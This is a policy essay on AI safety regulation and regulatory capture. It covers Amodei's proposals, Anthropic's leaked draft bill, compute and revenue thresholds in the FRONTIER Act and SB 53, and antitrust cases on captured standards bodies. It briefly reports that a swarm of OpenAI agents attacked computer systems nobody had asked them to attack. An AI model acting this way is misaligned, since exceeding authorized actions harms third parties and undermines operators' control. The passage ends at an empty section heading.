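Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He compares frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to secure their models and promptly report incidents. The essay promises "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals.

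In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It proposed three steps: each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this plan into five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier generally.

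Every developer above the threshold would have to pay for mandatory testing. It would probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost a company that had to build a testing team from scratch, because Anthropic already tests its own models for these dangers. Evaluators would be the most certain to profit, since the law would require developers to hire them. The public would also benefit if the tests worked.

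The government's power to block a model is riskier for the leading companies, because the company with the most capable model is likely to reach a dangerous capability first. If officials blocked its model, a competitor a few months behind would gain time to catch up and could learn from the decision what the government wanted. The leader would have the advantage instead if officials started blocking models only after its own comparable model was on sale.

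A requirement for embedded evaluators is a clearer example of a rule that would burden competitors more. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and has since begun working with some, so a legal requirement would add little to its costs. Amodei asks governments to require the other frontier companies to do the same. He may be right that evaluators inside a company catch things that a test of the finished model would miss, but Anthropic could believe in the practice and still profit from its competitors having to adopt it.

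Whether the speed limit preserves the leading company's advantage depends on which models it covers. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Suppose the leading company finishes a model on January 1, and a competitor finishes an equally capable one on April 1. If both must wait 90 days, the leader can start using its model for research on April 1 and the competitor on June 30, so the leader keeps its three-month advantage. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, the competitor's model is exempt, and both can start on April 1. A leader that wanted to protect its position would therefore ask for the wait to apply to every new frontier model.

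Anthropic has adopted its own wait, similar to the second, for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It lasts only 14 days, which Häggström, who wants the race stopped altogether, considers barely worth commenting on. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Investors apparently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading can't show whether they expected a law to help it.

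An agreement among companies to slow down would make customers wait longer for better models, and could spare every participant an expensive race. Amodei concedes that some such coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. He also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China, which would hurt chipmakers and Chinese developers and leave American developers with weaker foreign competition. Of all his demands, this one most clearly benefits the labs commercially, but it also has supporters who care only about national security.

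The last demand is that a federal bill leave room for other laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety rules, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law. Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticizes Anthropic for doing too little, agrees on both points. Stricter state laws would cost all developers money, but a large company can more easily employ lawyers in several states. Amodei's position on liability is harder to explain as self-interest, since companies would benefit from being able to use compliance with a federal law as a defense in court.

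OpenAI's federal blueprint puts more weight on the government's own evaluators. It would strengthen CAISI as the main public institution for testing frontier models and measuring how far AI is improving itself. It also calls for severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, and a national strategy covering compute, biological defense and cybersecurity. Taxpayers would presumably pay for a larger CAISI, just as the Chicago packers wanted them to pay for meat inspection. A startup would also have reason to want public funding, provided that CAISI had time to test its model. According to a review published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint looks like a list of duties but is a sequence, and its most important requirements depend on steps it doesn't spell out. Until somebody completed those steps, a company could support the duties without having to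 meet them.

### The draft bill that leaked

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the company's representatives had pitched it "quietly". Amodei had described his proposals publicly four months earlier, so readers could compare them with the text the company was giving to legislators.

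The draft was weaker in two important places. In June, Amodei had suggested that the government authorize and inspect any private organizations that did the testing. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit.

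Amodei had also said in June that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block one, and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

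The draft would also have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Hashim objects that the draft would have been rigid as well as weak, because the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what makes a model safe. However, he considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

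Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft by saying that it put the company's published ideas into bill form for a few congressional offices that had asked for this. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Cimino also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Amodei went further in early December. He admitted that the company should not have presented the document as a seemingly complete bill and that the clause on state laws was too broad, but denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation.

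Imprecise wording could explain the clause on state laws, but not the self-certified evaluators or the instructions to the court, which are specific choices. Hashim attributes them to fear of an administration that had already targeted Anthropic, and this explanation has some merit. The June essay had called for protection against political favoritism, and a judge can provide it for every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. But a bill can let a company appeal to a judge without requiring the judge to ignore the experts, and self-certified evaluators don't restrain a vindictive official.

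No legislature adopted the draft, so it can't be a completed case of capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, but it is good evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to accept. Self-certified evaluators and a high barrier to blocking would have been lenient for its competitors too, so the text looks much more like an attempt to weaken rules than to exclude rivals.

### The argument over motives

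In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws he thought were damaging startups. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that the company's support for regulation had drawn accusations of hype and capture.

Defenders of the labs reply that the duties fall on the largest companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest requirements for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This argument is strong for a startup with ten employees but weaker for a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold and must pay for much the same compliance work as a competitor twenty times its size.

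Those who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including those of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and helps fund Leading the Future. Any doubt that a commercial interest casts on Anthropic's case for regulation applies equally to an investor's case against it. Neither interest affects whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a question that testing can address.

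Some critics want regulation but object to who is designing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to provide them. This objection applies even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, because sincere people also write rules around the problems they know and the costs they can bear. Amodei partly agrees. His November essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

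Amodei now says that Anthropic will support state and federal bills that fit his five elements, or try to amend them. Its response to a bill that provides for licensed evaluators and lets a regulator suspend a model without first winning in court will be better evidence of its aims than another essay would be. Outsiders will need to see the amendments it proposes, but they saw the October draft only because somebody leaked it. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger transparency requirements for corporate advocacy. Congress could start by requiring companies to publish any bill text they give to its members.

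## Which developers the rules cover

A company that falls outside a safety law's definitions has no duties under it, so it doesn't need to weaken them. Legislators can set the threshold for coverage by training compute, by what a model can do, or by how much its developer earns or spends. A compute threshold covers a newcomer as soon as it trains a model with enough compute, even if it has no customers. A capability threshold covers it once its model passes a test of a skill such as carrying out cyberattacks, however little the model cost. Revenue thresholds exempt newcomers until they sell something, and spending thresholds exempt them until they have raised a lot of money.

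The level at which a threshold is set matters as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, compare a $5 million revenue threshold proposed in Colorado with a $100 billion one proposed in Texas. They argue that the first would catch many startups and that the second would still separate startups from large companies. But the Texas threshold would also have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, which each had far less than $100 billion in revenue in 2025. Appenzeller and Perault write for Andreessen Horowitz, whose investments in AI companies give it a reason to prefer a high threshold.

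### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, covers developers based on training compute and sets how heavy their duties are based on revenue and AI spending. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

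Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The safety framework and yearly audit would apply only to large developers, which would also have to register with the government and regularly report the risks from models they use internally. Only very large developers would need an IVO.

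Four invented companies show how the tiers work:

| Company | Training compute (operations) | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 10²⁷ | $40 billion | $60 billion | Very large |
| Pre-revenue lab | 5 × 10²⁶ | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |
| Small startup | 10²⁴ | $5 million | $30 million | Not covered |
| Company modifying an open-weight model | 10²³, on top of the original 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | $15 million | Unclear |

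The pre-revenue lab has spent enough for the top tier but falls in the bottom one, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests. King noticed this gap in the top tier, and the middle tier has it too. The lab would need no safety framework, audit or registration. It also wouldn't have to report regularly on internal use, although a lab with nothing on sale may be using its models only internally. Until it released a model, it would have to give the government little except incident reports.

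The gap in the middle tier would close soon after the lab began selling, since $50 million is little revenue for a company of that size, but the gap in the top tier could last for years.

King would put a developer in the top tier if it met either test. That would cover the pre-revenue lab, but the bill counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would enter the top tier by training one model just above the compute threshold. A test based on spending alone would cover the lab and leave out the supermarket chain. Protecting competition is a weak reason to exempt the lab, since compliance at $20 million a year would take only 0.5% of its spending.

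The federal bill's definition of an affiliate may contain another gap. California's SB 53 counts companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", but the federal bill mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the bill might not combine a parent's revenue with that of a subsidiary it owns directly. An incumbent could then put its research into a subsidiary with no sales and claim the lowest tier. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could prevent the argument by copying California's wording.

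It is also unclear whether the rules cover a company that modifies an open-weight model. The bill's compute total includes the original training run and any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts even when another company carried it out, a startup could become a frontier developer by adding a little training to a very large model. It would avoid the higher tiers but could still face the bill's daily penalties for failing to publish a report. Out of Control's newsletter post *More on SB 53* interprets similar language in California's law as exempting companies that customise someone else's model, though a reader replied that the text seemed to include the original compute. California's definition supports the exemption by referring to computing power that "the person has used", but the federal bill omits those words.

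Congress could count only a developer's own compute toward the threshold. This would protect startups, but removing a model's safeguards may take very little compute, so a company could make an open-weight model more dangerous without taking on any duties. A narrower rule could exempt ordinary customisation but still require a report from anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a model above the threshold.

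### How a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies

A fixed threshold covers more companies over time, as Ball warned, partly because chips are getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 70% less after three years. The compute behind frontier models has grown fivefold a year. If that continues, a company that matches today's frontier runs in three years would be using less than 1% of the leaders' compute, but a fixed threshold would still cover it.

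A fixed capability line can reach smaller companies even faster, because developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take

C ÷ fᵗ

after *t* years. With a threefold yearly fall, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own view, puts the fall at about tenfold a year, which would bring the requirement down to 10²³. The author's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

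Cheaper chips lower the cost further. Combined with the threefold fall, they would cut the cost of a training run from $100 million today to about $1.1 million in three years, or to about $30,000 with the tenfold one.

A newcomer would pay far more than that in practice. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. The Epoch AI post also warns that the evidence is poor, with published estimates of how fast compute requirements fall ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that work better at large scale, in which case a small company would benefit less. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much faster rate partly by giving subjective weights to different levels of capability. But even if compute requirements only halved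 each year, a company could reach today's frontier in three years with an eighth of the compute.

Whether a threshold should cover these smaller companies depends on what makes a model dangerous. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a small company trained it cheaply, so the law should cover that company, and public testing could reduce its costs. Cyberattack skills may be different, because if defenders have already fixed the weaknesses an old model could find, a test based on those weaknesses would burden small companies for little benefit.

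*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to test for one. Dangerous capabilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A compute threshold is easier to apply in advance because a company can estimate its compute before training starts.

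The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models based on their capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a definite cutoff. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it will reach smaller developers sooner.

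### Thresholds that officials can only raise

To account for rising compute, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary for AI Security, a Commerce Department official, raise but not lower the Act's compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Any increase would go through public rulemaking and take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

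One sensible reason for this restriction is that cheaper compute and inflation both push more companies over a fixed threshold, so the threshold can be expected to need raising. The restriction also stops an agency from extending its own reach without asking Congress, and stops incumbents from persuading officials to set a threshold low enough to cover a particular competitor.

But the bill also requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms, which can justify lowering the compute line. King objects that a developer might match the most advanced models with less compute than everyone else. This has happened on a smaller scale with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that Ball and Ramakrishnan say beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably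 won't)* explains that new reasoning methods could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the compute in the main phase of training.

The leading developers' newest models will probably stay above the bill's compute threshold, because those developers keep using more compute. The bill is more likely to fail to cover an efficient model that is slightly less capable, from a company that may have less experience with security.

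A power that lets officials relax the rules but not tighten them also invites capture by developers who want weaker rules. For example, a developer that has spent $25 billion could persuade the official to raise the top tier's spending threshold from $10 billion to $30 billion. That developer would leave the top tier without a vote in Congress, while a competitor that has spent $60 billion would remain. The public rulemaking would make the change visible, but the affected companies would have the strongest reasons to comment.

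King would let the official raise or lower the compute line, and would also cover any model that scored high enough on government-designated benchmarks. Whoever updated those benchmarks would help decide which companies the law covered. The separate revenue and spending lines would still exempt small developers from the audit and the framework if the compute line fell, which limits the risk to them. Congress could let officials lower the compute line but reserve for itself any decision to lower the revenue and spending lines.

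### Revenue in California, spending in the Carnegie proposal

California's SB 53 also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but it classes a frontier developer as "large" based solely on whether the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The pre-revenue lab would therefore avoid California's heavier duties too. Even if it earned $3 billion in its first year of sales, it would not become large until the following January, whereas the federal bill would recalculate every month.

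The federal bill and the California law can also classify an ordinary company differently. A developer with steady revenue of $400 million a year and $2 billion of AI spending over three years is large under the federal bill but not in California. With revenue of $600 million a year and $900 million of AI spending over three years, it would be large only in California.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million as part of changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators also removed the state attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, dropped a future requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The higher threshold helped mid-sized developers, but the other concessions also helped the largest ones,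 so protecting small companies cannot justify all of them.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, says the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. The department can recommend raising or lowering the threshold, whereas the federal bill allows changes in only one direction. However, the legislature may act slowly.

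AI companies and startups had urged New York to follow California's SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state then replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million test.

Out of Control criticises revenue tests because a model's danger has nothing to do with its developer's sales. A sudden increase in duties at $500 million in revenue can also discourage a company from growing past that point. The first objection is strong on safety grounds. The second seems weaker for AI, since few companies in a fast-growing market would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework.

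Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The law would cover the pre-revenue lab if the lab met this spending test, even if none of its models used 10²⁶ operations. It would exempt both the small startup and the company modifying an open-weight model.

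One argument for this approach is that training compute is becoming hard to define. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run or let a model keep learning after release, and lawmakers would have to specify which of these operations count. A company could then arrange its work to stay just below the threshold. Officials can track spending more easily, and the companies at the frontier change less often than their models.

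Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would help a foreign government build powerful systems, or two models might be dangerous only in combination. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if the company manages them badly. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it ships.

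Companies could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing their costs among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. They have no good answer to a second objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies too small for the law to cover. SB 53 has the same weakness, and the legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings that smaller developers may need "additional legislation" later.

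A spending test is still the best basis for expensive duties, because it identifies the companies that can afford them even before those companies have customers. It works less well for cheap duties such as incident reporting, which should also apply to a small company with a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act is therefore right to place light duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on wealthy developers, although its revenue tests undermine this structure.

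### Startups below the line

Amodei has defended SB 53 and the RAISE Act by pointing to their exemptions for smaller companies. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) replies that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. The exemptions are only partial for a startup that trains its own frontier model. SB 53 still requires it to publish a basic report on each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

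Most startups will never train such a model, so they object to the rules' indirect effects. *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025), from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, warned that the RAISE Act would discourage developers from releasing the open models that startups build on. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and researchers founded by IBM and Meta, predicted that the bill would amount to a ban on releasing large open models in New York. Both predictions came from opponents of the bill before its final amendments, and neither is evidence of what happened afterwards. Meta had also released large open models, so it shared the startups' interest in lighter duties.

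Customers and investors may also expect exempt companies to behave like covered ones. Mintz's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025) advises startups that following the law voluntarily can show they are ready for business and protect their reputations. Mintz is a law firm with an interest in selling such advice, but a bank choosing between two suppliers might well prefer the one with a safety framework. Mintz also thinks parts of SB 53 could reduce dominant companies' advantages.

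The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* welcomed New York's changes for small developers but still objected to a growing patchwork of state laws. Even an exempt company may have to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt in each state. These costs are plausible, but none of the groups gives a figure for them. They are probably much smaller than the cost of an audit. Clearer rules on modified models would remove some of these legal costs without exempting anyone who trains a frontier model.

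## Who writes the safety standards

A threshold determines which developers a law covers, but not how safe their models have to be. Somebody must write the tests, choose the passing scores and answer questions about unclear cases. Legislators rarely do this technical work themselves. In many industries, a private association of experts writes the standards and governments adopt them. Many of those experts work for companies that have to comply. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, companies had used such an association against a competitor's product.

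### The boiler committee

A low-water fuel cutoff stops the fuel to a heating boiler when the water falls low enough to risk an explosion. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered the market in the mid-1960s with a cutoff that waited briefly before acting, because water in a boiler bubbles and the level can seem to drop when it hasn't. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years.

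The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, published the industry's boiler code. The code was only advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. A subcommittee of volunteers interpreted the part on heating boilers. Its vice chairman, John James, was a vice president of M&M, and its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought M&M within the year.

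James and other M&M officials met Hardin and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, wording it to get a negative answer, and sent it under another M&M executive's name. An ASME employee followed the usual routine and passed it to Hardin, who chaired the subcommittee. The rules let a chairman reply alone if he treated the reply as "unofficial", so Hardin answered the letter himself, condemning time delays as unsafe. The employee signed his answer without checking it and sent it out on ASME stationery. An appeals court later pointed out that the reasoning was flawed, because a cutoff mounted high enough could allow for the delay and still stop the fuel in time.

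M&M's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Months later, Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. ASME put the complaint before the same subcommittee, which James now chaired. In June 1972 the parent committee conceded that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but "confirmed the intent" of the original answer and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary of the device. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the first letter, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

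Hydrolevel sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Before the trial it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit, for salvage value. M&M, which had gained from the letter, settled for $725,000. ASME went to trial, and the court ordered it to pay more than $7 million, which an appeals court found excessive.

The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five justices reasoned that ASME was liable because Hardin had appeared to speak for it, even if he was acting only for M&M. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it could protect itself by not finding out what its volunteers were doing. The dissenters warned that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and might stop answering them. But by then ASME had started publishing the inquiries and its replies, and the extra scrutiny had turned up a few errors.

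Intent is usually the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture to prove, but in this case there is written evidence. In a November 1973 memo, an M&M executive recommended keeping James because he was good at getting the bodies that wrote codes to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with a market share of more than 70%. The memo shows what the company wanted from James, even if the executive exaggerated his value.

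### The vote on plastic conduit

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt it with little or no change. In 1980 the code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, called conduit. A manufacturer named Indian Head had begun selling plastic conduit and proposed adding it to the code. There was some scientific basis for concern that the plastic would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, but one of the association's expert panels approved it. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

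The steel companies organized against it. At a trade association meeting that winter, everyone agreed to bring as many voters as possible, and Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, pledged at least 100, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. The steel group eventually recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied. They included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The group spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and attendance. At the meeting to vote on the proposal, leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, the other members had favored it by 390 to 164.

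Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which denied the appeal because it found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but hadn't violated them. A jury later agreed that Allied had broken no rule, and found that it had acted partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it set damages at $3.8 million, which antitrust law requires to be tripled. An AI company could likewise sincerely believe that open-weight models are dangerous and still rig a vote against them.

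Allied argued that antitrust law didn't apply because it had been lobbying. Under the Noerr doctrine, companies may jointly ask a government for a law that hurts their competitors. Governments routinely copied the electrical code into law, so Allied claimed that packing the meeting was an indirect way to petition them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense because no government had given the association official authority and its voters included people with money at stake. The Court added that obeying an association's rules doesn't make conduct lawful if the rules fail to stop interested members from biasing the result.

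The jury in that case awarded damages only for the harm that the code did in the market by itself, not for the harm that followed when governments wrote it into law. A startup that lost business because its competitors had rigged a private AI standard might therefore recover some of its losses, but not the larger ones it suffered once a government made the standard compulsory. Lawsuits also take longer than any AI startup could wait. Eight years passed between the conduit vote and the Supreme Court's decision, and eleven between Hardin's letter and the Hydrolevel ruling.

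### Interpretation, membership, voting and appeal

Companies tend to watch the drafting of standards closely, but Hydrolevel was harmed by an interpretation of an existing one. Suppose an AI standard requires "effective safeguards against misuse", and a startup asks whether its unusual method qualifies. If an employee of a leading lab drafts the answer, the startup could lose its customers because of a short letter, even though the standard has not changed. Staff with no ties to a developer should answer such questions, and the standards body should publish every question and reply with the names of the people who worked on them. Of these two measures, ASME's later procedure covered only publication.

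The fire association's membership rules were too open. A company could buy as many votes as it needed a few months before the meeting, and Allied sent 155 voters to Boston. An AI standards body would more likely have the opposite problem, because there are so few frontier developers that three or four could dominate a technical committee without recruiting anyone. Capping each interest group's share of the votes would help in both situations. Incumbents' engineers should still be able to give evidence, as a toxicologist sent by Allied could have done in Boston, since they may know about a danger nobody else has noticed.

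Appeals failed in both cases. ASME let James help judge a complaint about his own work, and the fire association's board considered only whether the steel group had broken a rule. A useful appeal would go to people who had no part in the original decision and could reconsider its technical merits.

### When a private board uses government power

The danger grows when a government gives an industry's members official authority. The law reserved six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board for practicing dentists elected by other dentists. By 2003, people without dental licenses were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation and sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license was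 a crime. State law didn't specify that whitening teeth was dentistry, but the newcomers left the market anyway. The Federal Trade Commission later took up the case and found plenty of evidence that the service was safe.

The board replied that federal antitrust law doesn't apply to a state's own policies. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has this immunity only if the restriction follows a clearly expressed state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not participate in the market itself. It must also actually make a decision, because the possibility of review isn't enough. The Court was concerned that people can confuse their own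 interests with the public's without noticing, though it didn't accuse the dentists of bad faith.

This rule would apply if California, for example, let a board of AI developers decide who could release a model. It wouldn't directly govern a federal standards body, whose antitrust protection would depend on what Congress wrote, but its requirements are still a good test for one. An agency that approved every AI standard it received because it had nobody who could evaluate them would be supervising in name only.

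### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a private body to write standards for frontier AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerages. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which means that the industry it regulates funds it, and it writes and enforces the industry's rules under government supervision.

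Industry would provide most of the new body's funding, so that the body could afford skilled staff and large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds that independent members would be a majority, and that industry and government would also have seats. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Other models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

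At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was involved. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", it could become mandatory, and a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. It would at first consult the leading labs when developing them, and later build its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

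The voluntary period is useful because nobody yet knows how to test these models well, and a bad compulsory test would be hard to remove. But it would also let the companies that joined early shape the tests around their own systems. If four labs spent a year helping to design a deception test that requires access to a model's written reasoning, a newcomer whose model works differently might fail the compulsory version for reasons unrelated to safety. The labs would also know what was in the early tests. The body should therefore have its secret tests ready before any review becomes mandatory, whereas Hassabis expects them only "eventually".

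Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the testing had proved itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Kahn's *A FINRA for AI* (2026), understands the practical case for starting with voluntary review but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory. Without one, a lab that preferred voluntary rules could keep finding fault with the tests. The proposal also doesn't specify who would interpret the standards, what score would count as a pass, or how a developer could appeal. The boiler and conduit cases suggest these details matter at least as much as the board's membership.

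### From the Treasury to a stalled order

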